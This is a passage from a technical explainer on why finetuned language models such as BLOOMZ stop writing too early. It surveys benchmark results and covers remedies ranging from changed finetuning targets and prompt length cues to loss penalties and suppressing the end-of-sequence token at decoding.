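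Two results described earlier fit this account. The clinical dialogue models in *TD-DPO* gave EOS a lower probability after preference training, and Flan-T5 wrote longer summaries after training on GPT-4's rankings.

The answer lengths measured by Poddar and colleagues also let us compare Vicuna-13B with the chat version of Llama-2-13B. Both have the same base model, but Vicuna was finetuned only on ShareGPT conversations, while Meta also used preference training for its chat model. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens for 1,024 questions from each dataset.

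| Dataset | Reference answer | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-13B chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 68 | 84 | 176 | 78 | 123 |
| GooAQ | 27 | 89 | 219 | 63 | 142 |
| MS MARCO | 23 | 95 | 169 | 40 | 128 |
| NarrativeQA | 7 | 38 | 37 | 23 | 45 |
| TweetQA | 4 | 49 | 72 | 13 | 23 |

On the three datasets with the longest reference answers, Llama-2-13B chat wrote about twice as much as Vicuna. Their finetuning data also differed, so preference training may not be the only cause. GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, wrote more than the older GPT-3.5 on every dataset, but OpenAI has not published enough about either model's training to explain why.

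Poddar and colleagues labelled the parts of 500 answers from ten models and found that the core answer made up only about 42% of the text. The rest included explanations, background, pleasantries and irrelevant material. By 2024, then, the typical fault of a chat model on factual questions was writing too much, whereas BLOOMZ wrote too little.

Preference training can reward answers for matching the requested length rather than for being long. Bai and colleagues applied it to their 9-billion-parameter model with about 50,000 general pairs and 4,000 pairs of long texts, where they chose the preferred answer partly by how closely it matched the requested length. The length score for requests of over 4,000 words rose from 80.3 to 90.3, and human judges preferred the resulting model's texts to the original's 58% of the time.

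Preference training doesn't always make answers more complete. Ye and colleagues compared Vicuna with StableVicuna, a version with added preference training, and found that the completeness score fell from 3.70 to 3.39 out of 5. They suspect the preference data was lower quality than the conversations used to train Vicuna.

### Requests for long documents in 2025

Longer everyday answers did not mean that models could write long documents on request. Two benchmarks from spring 2025 tested this ability. Developers have since replaced most of the models they covered, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

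*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to novels. The models could write up to 16,000 tokens, but most stayed within about 3,000. Only Alibaba's Qwen-Max and a LongWriter model went well beyond that. These results may overstate the models' limits, because only 214 of the tasks included a length requirement and 3,000 tokens may have been enough for many of the others. Longer outputs also did not always score higher. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score among the existing models, at 8.55 out of 10, while LongWriter had 7.91.

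Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested how well 26 models follow length instructions. They paired each of 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and set each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, which gave 10,800 prompts.

When the prompt asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models had an average score below 60 out of 100. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. Scores fell as the requested length increased, and at 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

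The scoring is strict, however. If *d* is the difference between the actual and requested lengths as a share of the requested length, the score is 100 × e^(5*d*) for outputs that are too short and 100 × e^(−2*d*) for those that are too long. The same output can get a very different score from the two benchmarks:

| Output length as a share of the request | LongWriter's length score | LIFEBENCH score |
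|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 8 |
| 80% | 88 | 37 |
| 90% | 94 | 61 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 150% | 83 | 37 |
| 200% | 67 | 14 |

A text only 18% too short scores about 40. Most people who ask for 5,000 words would be satisfied with 4,100, so a score below 40 does not prove that a model failed in practice.

In a second, more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly as much as its output limit allowed if that was lower. Even in the longest tenth of each model's outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length. The Qwen models faced shorter requests because their output limits were fairly low. Apart from the Qwen models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models that fell short stopped well before their output limits, so the limits didn't cause the shortfall.

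LIFEBENCH also reports mixed results for LongWriter. On requests for 8,192 words, the two LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points higher than the ordinary chat models from the same families. Averaged over all lengths, though, the Llama version scored 31.9, below the 38.1 of Llama's own chat model. It missed the requested length by 102% on average, compared with 70% for the chat model. Bai and colleagues had found no such side effect in their GLM model, but LIFEBENCH has many more short requests, where overly long answers lower the score most.

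Several things may cause the remaining shortfall. For most of these models, the finetuning data is not public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether it lacked long targets. Zhang and colleagues found that models also miscount the words they have written. When models were asked to add a word count to a long text, the count they gave tended to be too high. GLM-4-9B's chat model repeated the number in the request, however much it had written.

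Models that reason before they answer can partly correct for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, drafted a response, counted the words and revised it if the count was wrong. This helped with short texts but failed with long ones. Reasoning also did not always improve results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7 on exact lengths, lower than the 54.3 scored by DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first.

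Some models broke off early or replied that they could not write the full text. At 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of responses on average. Zhang and colleagues also saw refusals in a base model, so finetuning is not the only cause. Blocking the EOS token would not fix a refusal, because it would only force the model to add text after an answer that is already complete.

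## Changing the finetuning

If short targets teach a model to stop too early, developers can change the targets, their prompts, or the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues tried three such changes on BLOOMZ, but its translations stayed far too short. Researchers have had more success with other models, especially when the prompt specifies the answer's length.

### Three changes to the BLOOMZ recipe

The researchers tested each change on the EU laws described earlier, whose reference translations average 1,965 characters. The last column applies BLEU's brevity penalty to the average output length to give the score that a flawless text of that length would get.

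| Change | Finetuning tokens | Average output, in characters | BLEU | BLEU of a flawless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 billion | 122 | 0.00 | 0.00003 |
| Stop finetuning early | 6 billion | 155 | 0.00 | 0.0008 |
| Remove loss normalisation | 13 billion | 364 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Make long tasks 10% of the data | 13 billion | 136 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

The BLEU scores are a poor guide to quality, because even a perfect translation of 364 characters would score only about 1.2. The bottom row's score of 0.06 is about 400 times higher than an output of 136 characters could achieve. Even a perfect output would need roughly 230 characters to reach it. BLEU pools all the documents translated with one prompt, so some prompts, or one of the two translation directions, must have produced much longer text than others.

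If finetuning stops early, the model trains on fewer single-sentence targets, which make up most of xP3. Stopping early also halves the compute used for finetuning, but it added only 33 characters to the average output.

Removing the normalisation gives every token equal weight, so long targets count for more. This tripled the output length but lowered accuracy on the understanding tasks by 10%, so the researchers put the normalisation back. Accuracy probably fell because the targets for multiple-choice and classification tasks often have only a few tokens and count for much less without the normalisation. LongWriter leaves the normalisation out because its main goal is long outputs.

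Adding long tasks, such as writing a news article from its title, lengthened the output by 14 characters. Only one model was finetuned per change, so a difference that small could be chance. The change could also be expected to do little, because the normalisation was still in place and an entire article counted no more than a one-word answer. In addition, a request for a news article looks nothing like a request for a translation, so the model could learn to write at length for one and briefly for the other. LongWriter's long examples made up only 3% of its data but worked far better, probably because they resembled the test prompts.

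For the released models, Muennighoff and colleagues combined early stopping with the added long tasks, kept the normalisation and recommended a minimum generation length for long outputs. They used validation scores to choose each model's stopping point, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 8.4 billion tokens. The largest BLOOMZ trained on 2.09 billion, less than a sixth of the original 13 billion.

The changes were tested on the EU laws only one at a time. If the gains from early stopping and long tasks added up, the average output would be about 170 characters, still less than a tenth of the reference length.

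### Stating the expected form in the prompt

Models that answer questions about images have had a similar problem. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) finetuned such a model on 13 datasets, many of which had answers of a word or two. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model answered "yes" when shown a picture and asked, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail."

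Liu and colleagues blamed two features of the finetuning. Some prompts consisted of just a question and a label for the answer, and did not indicate whether the answer should be a word or a paragraph. The InstructBLIP team had also left the language model unchanged and trained only the Q-Former, a smaller network that turns image features into inputs for the language model. The Q-Former therefore had to control answer length through those inputs, and Liu and colleagues doubted that it had the capacity to do so.

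Dai and colleagues had foreseen this risk, however, and put words such as "short" and "briefly" into some of the templates for short-answer datasets. Their examples include paragraph-long descriptions, so the model did not always answer briefly. Marking only some of the short-answer prompts may not have been enough.

For their own model, LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the short-answer questions: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." They left conversational prompts unchanged, and they also trained the language model.

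Like the length labels in *Multi-LexSum*, the added sentence gives the model a cue for when to stop early, so training on short targets need not make it more likely to stop early after other prompts.

The model may have had little to learn from the short targets. Before any finetuning on visual instructions, LLaVA answered a question about the colour of a man's shirt with a full sentence, but it answered "Yellow." when the prompt included an extra sentence asking for a short answer. A model that already follows this instruction gives EOS a high probability after the short answer, so training on that target should change it less.

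Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter version. MME consists of yes/no questions, and MM-Vet uses GPT-4 to score answers in free conversation.

| Finetuning data | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With VQA-v2, a short-answer dataset | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| With VQA-v2 and the added sentence | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |

The added sentence clearly helped with yes/no questions, but the conversation scores do not fit the theory that short answers damaged conversation and the sentence repaired it. MM-Vet scores rose in the second row and fell in the third, the opposite of what that theory implies. The changes are small, though, and MM-Vet does not measure length directly.

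The finished LLaVA-1.5 provides better evidence. About 70% of its 665,000 finetuning examples had short targets, such as single words, option letters, captions or coordinates, and each of these came with an instruction about the form of the answer. When shown a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car, the model wrote one sentence if the user asked for a short explanation and a full paragraph if the user asked for detail. These examples were selected, but they show that a model can train mostly on short targets and still write at length.

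The model also followed formatting instructions that it had not trained on. One test includes questions that cannot be answered from the picture. When the prompt told the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, it did so for 67.8% of them, up from 11.1%.

This remedy only requires developers to add a sentence to each short-answer template. It would probably help BLOOMZ more with questions than with translation. A translation's length depends on its source, and a model learns nothing about how to translate a whole law from a prompt that asks for a one-sentence translation of a one-sentence text.

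### Adding and selecting long targets

Early task collections had few long targets. In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) counted the English tasks whose outputs averaged more than 50 words. They found 12 among the 1,613 tasks in SuperNI and 7 among the 1,762 in BIG-Bench, the collection that BIG-Bench Hard comes from.

To get long targets cheaply, LongForm started with texts that people had already written. It took 10,000 web pages and 5,000 Wikipedia extracts, and used GPT-3 to write an instruction that each text could answer. Further examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to guides and existing datasets brought the total to 27,739. The targets averaged 291 words, though the Wikipedia extracts averaged only 57. For 30% of the examples, LongForm added a hint about length to the instruction, such as a number of sentences or a request for detail.

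They finetuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and scored them with METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference text and gives recall more weight than precision. On kinds of writing they had not been trained on, these models scored at least 35% higher than earlier finetuned models such as Flan-T5 and Alpaca. The new data also produced better MMLU results than the FLAN data, so training on long targets need not reduce accuracy on understanding tasks.

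The gain in METEOR is what we would expect if longer targets fixed early stopping, but it does not prove that they did. METEOR favours recall, so a model can score higher either by writing more than one sentence or by writing better content. The comparison also involves different base models and kinds of data.

LongWriter also paired web texts with invented instructions, but its model's outputs did not get longer. Köksal and colleagues had an easier goal, since their texts had hundreds of words rather than thousands. They also chose cleaner pages, using only those that Reddit users had recommended, and drew them from 10,000 groups of similar texts. Perhaps most importantly, long texts were the main part of their finetuning data, whereas LongWriter's were a small addition to 180,000 ordinary chat examples.

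A developer can also remove the shortest targets from an existing collection. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aya Model* with xP3x, the extended version of xP3. At least two people inspected every template and recommended removing it if its outputs were very short or empty, it nearly repeated another template, or it contained errors. The researchers removed half of the English templates and 36% of the multilingual ones, but these accounted for less than a fifth of the examples.

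The average length rose by 7% for English examples and 17% for multilingual ones, a modest change. The paper calls this instruction length but attributes the increase to the short answers in academic datasets, so the figure may include the targets. The remaining xP3x targets average 780 characters, compared with 501 for the answers that native speakers wrote for the project. Many of the remaining targets could still be short, since a few long news articles are enough to raise the average.

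Üstün and colleagues then finetuned the 13-billion-parameter mT5, the base of the largest mT0, on the pruned collection and several new sources. In seven languages, people preferred the resulting model, Aya, 75% of the time over a version of mT0 finetuned on xP3x.

Longer targets probably explain only part of this. Aya scored 11.7% higher than the other model on tasks that require writing, but it also scored 13.1% higher on tasks where a model only chooses among answers, which a tendency to stop early cannot affect. The new data also included answers by native speakers, translations and answers from a stronger model.

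### Finetuning on the 1,000 longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on selecting long targets, in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They finetuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. They compared this model with others finetuned on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had carefully selected or written by hand.

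The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses the same 805 instructions as the earlier version but compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Finetuning data | Average answer, in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 2.74% |
| 1,000 highest-rated Alpaca examples | 745 | 2.69% |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 2.74% |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 1,810 | 3.16% |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.00% |

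Finetuning on the longest 2% of Alpaca's examples made answers three times as long as finetuning on the whole dataset. The same older OpenAI model wrote the target answers in both cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of target length better than one between datasets from different sources. But the longest examples may involve different kinds of request from the rest, and the two models trained for different numbers of passes through their data.

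The win rates barely differ except in the bottom row, where the answers are slightly shorter but the win rate is almost twice as high because GPT-3.5 had improved their style, structure and detail. So length alone did little to raise the win rate under this judge.

Direct comparisons between the models showed clearer differences. On 1,030 instructions from five test sets, GPT-4 rated the answer from the model trained on the longest examples as better 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's answer as better 28.3% of the time. The rest were ties. Google's PaLM-2 also rated the model trained on the longest examples as better more often.

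People agreed with the models about Alpaca. They preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements, although they were told to ignore length. This test did not include the LIMA model.

LIMA's targets are more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest in Alpaca, yet models finetuned on the two sets wrote answers of similar length on the five test sets. Zhao and colleagues concluded that answer length was not the main reason their Alpaca model beat the LIMA model. But on AlpacaEval, the Alpaca model's answers were a third longer. With a larger base model, Llama-2-13B, the two models' answers were equally long, and the LIMA model had the higher win rate (5.64% against 4.80%).

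The LIMA result also shows that longer targets do not always produce longer outputs. In the LongWriter tests, outputs stayed close to the length cap on the training data, but those prompts asked for texts longer than the cap. Most ordinary questions need only a few paragraphs, and once the targets are long enough for that, making them even longer seems to have little effect.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues used prompts to make the models' responses similar in length. They asked a Mistral-7B model finetuned on all of Alpaca to write a certain number of paragraphs, which raised its average response to 197 tokens. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples, whose responses averaged 184 tokens. Long targets therefore seem to improve the quality of a model's responses as well as their length.

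The drawback was that some answers ran on too long. Raising the limit on AlpacaEval answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased their average length from 1,810 to 2,290 characters. Only answers that had hit the old limit could get longer, each by at most 2,048 tokens (about 9,000 characters), so at least one answer in twenty must have hit it. The extra text did not improve the win rate, which went from 3.16% to 3.11%.

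More training seems to reduce this problem. Zhao and colleagues tracked a model as it trained repeatedly on the rewritten long examples, with random noise added to the inputs. After an early phase, its answers grew steadily shorter while its win rate kept rising. Since the targets stayed the same, the model was probably getting better at recognising where an answer should end.

This complicates the explanation for early stopping in BLOOMZ. Muennighoff and colleagues attributed the longer outputs after 6 billion tokens to the smaller number of short targets. But if answers also get shorter with more training on long targets, part of the increase in length could come from training on fewer examples of stopping, whatever the length of the target.

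### Training on the instructions as well

The usual loss covers only target tokens, so an example with a long instruction and a one-word answer gives the model very little to learn from. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, included the instruction's tokens in the loss, leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat template. For an instruction of m tokens and a target of n tokens:

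loss = (loss on the m instruction tokens) + (loss on the n target tokens)

The researchers expected that training on the instruction as well as the target would reduce overfitting, which happens when a model learns the training answers too closely and does worse on new prompts. With a 100-token instruction and a 10-token target, the model learns from 110 tokens instead of 10.

The gains were largest where instructions were long and targets short. With two such sets of 13,533 examples, mainly from older benchmarks, the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval roughly doubled, from 4.4% to 9.8% and from 5.1% to 10.1%. With LIMA, which has long targets, the win rate stayed at 33%. So the method closed only a small part of the gap between short-target data and LIMA.

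There is some evidence that the method reduced overfitting. After finetuning on LIMA, the loss on the training answers was higher than with the usual method (1.45 against 1.37), but the loss on answers from another dataset was lower (1.17 against 1.32). However, scores on MT-Bench, a test with two-part conversations, fell slightly for two of the seven finetuning datasets.

Including the instruction in the loss also did not consistently make outputs longer. When Shi, Yang and colleagues finetuned models this way on different amounts of data from one large mixture, the outputs were about as long as with the usual loss. This is not surprising, because the added labels are for positions before the answer begins. They lower the EOS token's share of the loss, from 1 in 10 tokens to 1 in 110 in the example above. But the same share of targets still ends after the answer's first sentence, so the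 stopping probability that minimizes the loss there is unchanged.

### Penalising early EOS tokens

A developer can also add a term to the loss that directly lowers the probability of an early EOS token. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) does this for preference training. Preference training can also make answers too long, so several newer methods score each answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total.

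Gupta and colleagues argue that this correction can make models stop too early. In two base models, they found that longer answers tend to have a higher average log-probability per token. Training lowers the scores of rejected answers, and a model could lower them by ending poor answers sooner, without learning what is wrong with them. The argument is somewhat loose because the rejected answers in a training batch have fixed lengths, so any shortening would have to arise indirectly, when the model writes its own answers.

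Their remedy adds a penalty for every answer that is shorter than the longest answer to the same prompt. If an answer has n tokens and the longest has N:

penalty = λ × P(EOS at position n) × (N − n)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the longest answer has 300 tokens, the weight on the EOS probability is 250λ for an answer of 50 tokens, 50λ for one of 250 tokens and zero for the longest. The penalty applies to both preferred and rejected answers.

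Raising λ made the answers of a Mistral-7B model steadily longer, and a moderate value gave the best balance between length and quality. REFA's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for answer length, was 22.8%. The rate for SimPO, which uses the average log-probability without a penalty, was 21.5%. With Llama-3-8B, the rates were 25.6% for REFA and 22.0% for SimPO. REFA's main loss also differs from SimPO's, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the penalty alone.

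Another version sets a token budget, penalising EOS probability before the budget is reached and rewarding it afterwards. Increasing λ moved the average answer length towards the budget, which ranged from 128 to 512 tokens. Enforcing the budget too strictly made the answers worse.

REFA addresses a side effect of preference training and not short finetuning targets, but the same idea could work there. Suppose that a share q of targets end after the first sentence, and that the developer adds a penalty of k × p, where p is the model's probability of stopping at that point. The part of the loss that depends on p becomes:

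−q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p) + k × p

Without the penalty, the best value of p is q. With q = 0.9, a penalty of k = 1 lowers the best p to 0.68, and k = 5 lowers it to 0.18. With k = 5, the model would usually write a second sentence, although nine in ten of its targets have only one.

It is hard to know when to apply the penalty. REFA compares several answers to the same prompt, but an xP3 example has only one target, so the data doesn't show whether a longer answer would have been better. Penalizing every short target would also push the model to keep writing after a complete one-sentence translation.

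*Rainbow Padding* (2025) and *BackPlay* (2026) instead reduce the number of EOS labels that count in the loss for diffusion language models. That would not work for BLOOMZ, because each of its targets has only one EOS label, and the model needs it to learn to stop.

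## Suppressing the end-of-sequence token at inference

Blocking the EOS token lengthened BLOOMZ's translations far more than any change to its finetuning did. Anyone who runs the model can do this, because it requires no training data or parameter changes. But forcing a model to keep writing does not by itself make the extra text useful, and the two main tests of the method had conflicting results.

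### How the method works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. For a minimum generation length of m tokens, EOS suppression adds one operation to the loop:

1. The model computes the scores for the next token.
2. If the output has fewer than m tokens so far, the program changes the score of EOS to minus infinity.
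3. The program converts the scores into probabilities. EOS gets a probability of zero, and the rest add up to one.
4. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and returns to the first step.

Suppose EOS has a probability of 0.60 and three other tokens have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppressing EOS divides each of the three by their sum, 0.40, which gives new probabilities of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. Their relative sizes stay the same.

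Suppression sets the stopping probability to zero until the output has m tokens but does not lower it afterwards, so the model can stop at the very next step. If the stopping probability is otherwise 0.03 at every token, suppression raises the mean length from 33 tokens to m + 33.

With greedy decoding, suppressing EOS can't change anything before the model's usual stopping point, because some other token already had the highest probability at each earlier step. The output is therefore the original answer with more text after it. Conversely, *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method that shortens answers by raising the scores of stop tokens always outputs the beginning of the original answer. All 192 answers in the paper's final test were consistent with the proof.

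If a model has learned to compress an explanation into one vague sentence, enforcing a minimum length leaves that sentence unchanged, so any improvement has to come from the text after it.

### The result on EU laws

The reference translations of the EU laws average about 491 tokens, so Muennighoff and colleagues set a minimum of 768 tokens to make the output at least as long as the reference. BLEU rose from 0.00 to 9.05, and the average output grew from 122 characters to 3,072.

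That last figure, 3,072 characters, is exactly four times the 768-token minimum. The researchers also used a ratio of four to convert 1,965 characters into about 491 tokens, so they may have calculated the 3,072 from the minimum instead of counting characters. Either way, the figure suggests that outputs ended at the minimum, about 56% past the average reference, though the paper doesn't give the spread of lengths to confirm this. A model that stops only at the end of a sentence would usually run slightly past the minimum, so the program may also have capped outputs at 768 tokens.

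BLEU has no separate penalty for long outputs, but surplus text lowers precision. The score of 9.05 falls between two rough estimates of this effect. A perfect translation of 491 tokens followed by 277 tokens that match nothing in the reference would score about 64. A perfect first sentence of 122 characters followed by 2,950 characters that match nothing would score about 4.

The actual score is above the lower figure, so some of the forced text probably matched the references. The model could evidently translate more than it did when it was allowed to stop, although stock legal phrases may account for some of the matches. But the score is far below 64, so excess length can't be the only problem with these translations.

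A BLEU score of 9 does not support Muennighoff and colleagues' claim that the method is an effective way to get long generations "of good quality", and they report no human ratings of the translations. The low score may be partly due to the model or the prompts rather than the forced length, since BLOOMZ's scores on single sentences also depended heavily on the prompt.

Running the unfinetuned BLOOM with the same minimum, or matching the minimum to each law, would have helped to separate these causes. With the minimum that was used, a law with a 200-token reference translation would have had at least 568 surplus tokens, or 74% of the output.

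### Blocking the EOS token for 150 tokens

Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, then used EOS suppression to test whether judges preferred this model only because it wrote more. They blocked EOS until after the 150th token in two other versions of Llama-2-7B, one finetuned on all of Alpaca and one on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest.

The average answer lengths then came close to that of the model trained on long answers. That model's answers were still clearly better than those of the other two models when judged by GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Zhao and colleagues concluded that forcing a model to generate more tokens does not effectively improve its answers.

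The experiment shows only that the weaker models still gave worse answers than a better model when EOS was blocked. It doesn't show whether blocking EOS improved or worsened their answers, which would require comparing each model with and without the block.

Two models with the same average length can also write very different amounts on individual prompts. A model that can stop at any point can write 50 tokens for an easy question and 300 for a hard one. With a minimum of 150 tokens, it has to write at least that much for both, so some of its answers will contain padding.

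The two tests may have had different results because only the translation task gives the model an obvious way to continue. When BLOOMZ finishes translating the first sentence of the law, the next sentence is still in its input. A chat model that has answered a question in one sentence has no similar guide to what to add. If this explanation is right, EOS suppression should work best for tasks where the input determines most of the output, such as translation, but nobody has compared the two kinds of task in one model.

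### What happens after a finished answer

Finetuning trains a model to produce EOS after a complete target, but gives no examples of what else to write there. If a program blocks EOS at that point, the model has to rely on patterns from pretraining. It may repeat itself, change the subject, pad the answer or begin a new question.

Renormalising the probabilities makes this worse when the model samples at random. If EOS has a probability of 0.98, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.02. Removing EOS multiplies their probabilities by 50, so a token that would have come up once in 1,000 attempts now comes up once in 20. The higher the probability of EOS, the more blocking it amplifies unlikely tokens.

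A BLOOMZ user saw both the benefit and something like the failures. In *generating lists*, a discussion thread on the model's download page, i-am-neo (2022) described asking two small versions of the model for at least five search terms related to the Vietnamese phrase for "artificial neural network". The answer was "Neural network", followed by EOS. The user got a list after a member of BigScience suggested setting a minimum length of 50 tokens.

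Later, the same user asked a 3-billion-parameter BLOOMZ for the main points of an article. With one prompt, it gave a correct point and then repeated it, and with another, it gave a correct point followed by "Yes. Yes. Yes". When asked for an outline, it gave three points that were not in the article. The user did not say whether a minimum length still applied, so these outputs only illustrate how a BLOOMZ model can fail when it keeps writing.

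BLOOMZ models can get stuck in this way even without a minimum length. In *Output token lengths of smaller models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that their finetuned small BLOOMZ models produced one or two correct tokens, then random text that repeated until it hit the upper limit. Blocking EOS would not have helped, because these models were already failing to stop.

There are far fewer measurements than examples. Muennighoff and colleagues report the BLEU score and length of the forced translations, but not how much of the text was repeated or unrelated to the law. The closest evidence comes from small networks that Newman and colleagues trained on SCAN. Blocking EOS until the correct length helped their Transformers by an amount that depended on the training data. A Transformer trained on outputs of up to 22 actions still got only about half of the longer ones right.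 So even with the correct length, the result depends on whether the network can continue the task.

A simple test for larger models would count repeated word sequences before and after the point where the model would have stopped. With greedy decoding, that point is easy to find by running the same prompt without a minimum length.

Programs can also forbid repetition directly. *Utilities for Generation*, in Hugging Face's documentation for the Transformers library, gives an example with the smallest BLOOMZ model. When Alice says that she loves cats and asks what Bob loves, the model repeats her words as Bob's reply. When the program forbids every two-token sequence that appears in the prompt, Bob instead replies, "My cats are very cute."

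A rule that blocks only exact repetition would damage the translation of a law, which has to repeat the same legal terms. It also wouldn't stop the model from drifting or making things up.

### Choosing the minimum

If we know a translation's expected length, we can use the BLEU formula to calculate how much a badly chosen minimum length lowers the score. In the table, we assume that the model translates perfectly, stops exactly at the minimum, and fills any extra length with text that matches nothing in the reference.

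| Minimum as a share of the right length | Highest possible BLEU |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37 |
| 80% | 78 |
| 90% | 89 |
| 100% | 100 |
| 110% | 91 |
| 125% | 80 |
| 156% | 64 |
| 200% | 50 |

Near the right length, errors in either direction are about equally bad. But the model can still write past a minimum that is slightly too low, whereas a minimum that is too high forces it to pad. It therefore seems sensible to set the minimum a little low, especially for readers, who may find invented text at the end of a law worse than a clause they can see is missing.

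For translation, a developer can set a separate minimum for each document. Multiplying the document's token count by the ratio of target to source tokens in a sample of existing translations gives an expected length, and the minimum can be 80% or 90% of that. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same minimum for every law, which was simpler but bound to be wrong for many of them.

A minimum length is harder to set for open-ended requests, because a good answer might take 30 words or 800. The program could let the model answer freely and apply a minimum only if the answer fails a check, such as a count of the terms when the user asked for five search terms. It could also generate several answers with different minimums and have a person or a judge model choose, although a judge that favours long answers would tend to pick the one with the highest minimum.

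To choose a useful minimum m, a length predictor would have to learn from texts of the right length. Most predictors learn from the outputs of the model they serve. The one in *Length Value Model* estimates how much a given model will write, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would work for an unrelated model. A predictor trained on BLOOMZ's answers would predict another short answer.

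### Stop tokens, stop strings and software settings

Many chat models have more than one stop token, such as one for the end of a turn and one for the end of the whole text. Blocking only one may make the others more likely. In the worked example above, suppose the token with a probability of 0.20 also ends the output. Blocking EOS alone would raise that token's probability to 0.50, so the output would still end half the time.

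Some software also stops generating at certain strings of text, such as the return statement followed by a new line that ended programs in the HumanEval tests. These strings are harder to block because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways, so in some software a stop string can end the output before it reaches the minimum length. A developer who needs a firm minimum has to switch off the stop strings or ignore them until the output reaches that length.

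Hugging Face's Transformers library has two minimum-length settings, and confusing them can make the method fail without warning. The older one, `min_length`, also counts the prompt for decoder-only models such as BLOOMZ. With a 500-token prompt, a `min_length` of 768 guarantees only 268 new tokens. `min_new_tokens` counts only what the model writes. The problem does not arise with mT0, which keeps the input separate from the output.

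In vLLM, a program for running models on servers, the setting is `min_tokens`, which suppresses EOS and any other stop tokens the user has listed. Its default is 0, and the default upper limit is only 16 tokens, so a user who wants a long output has to raise both. Short outputs are sometimes due to such a limit rather than the model, and an output that breaks off mid-sentence is a sign of this.

vLLM also has an `ignore_eos` setting, which works differently. The model can still generate EOS, but the program carries on afterwards. In some models' pretraining data, EOS separates unrelated documents, so text that follows it may well be about something else. A minimum length avoids that particular problem by keeping EOS out of the text.

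### Smaller penalties on the EOS token

A program can lower the score of EOS by a fixed amount instead of blocking it. If EOS has a probability p and the program subtracts b from its score, the new probability is:

p′ = p × e^(−b) / (p × e^(−b) + 1 − p)

| Original probability of EOS | After subtracting 2 | After subtracting 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 89% |

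A penalty therefore has a large effect when the probability of stopping is moderate and a small one when it is close to 1. That is an advantage if a probability close to 1 means the answer is complete. In BLOOMZ, it may only mean that most training targets ended at a similar point.

A penalty could also correct the distortion caused by normalising loss by target length, as the BLOOMZ recipe does. In the illustrative data with 10-token and 500-token targets, this normalisation multiplied the odds of stopping after nine tokens by 50. Subtracting the logarithm of 50, about 3.9, from the EOS score would bring the odds back to 9 to 1, so the model would still usually stop early. Real targets vary in length, so no single penalty would correct the distortion exactly.

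The only direct measurement here is of shortening answers. Zhang and colleagues raised the EOS score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. Its answers averaged 307 tokens and were right 29% of the time. When the researchers instead steered the whole answer towards a shorter solution, the model was right 46% of the time at almost the same length. Adjusting the EOS score alone seems to be a crude way to control length, since the rest of the answer does not adapt.

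People who use a model through a company's servers often can't change its decoding loop, but several hosted services and software packages let users add fixed amounts to token scores, as Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. Their method learns one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary and applies these adjustments at every step. When they set it up to shorten maths solutions without losing accuracy, it cut the average solution from 941 tokens to 864 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but hardly changed the length for a Qwen model.

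A user could try the same control to make EOS less likely, if the service allows it for that token. But the adjustment is fixed, so a penalty strong enough to guarantee 500 tokens would still apply at token 501, and the output would probably run until it hit the upper limit.

The Transformers library has a tool for preventing overly long output. It raises the score of EOS by a growing amount from a chosen position onwards. In Hugging Face's example with GPT-2, fast growth ended the text mid-sentence, after "which", while slow growth let the sentence finish. A developer could combine a forced minimum length with a slowly rising EOS score, so that the model has to reach the minimum but does not go far beyond it.

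### Asking for length and writing in sections

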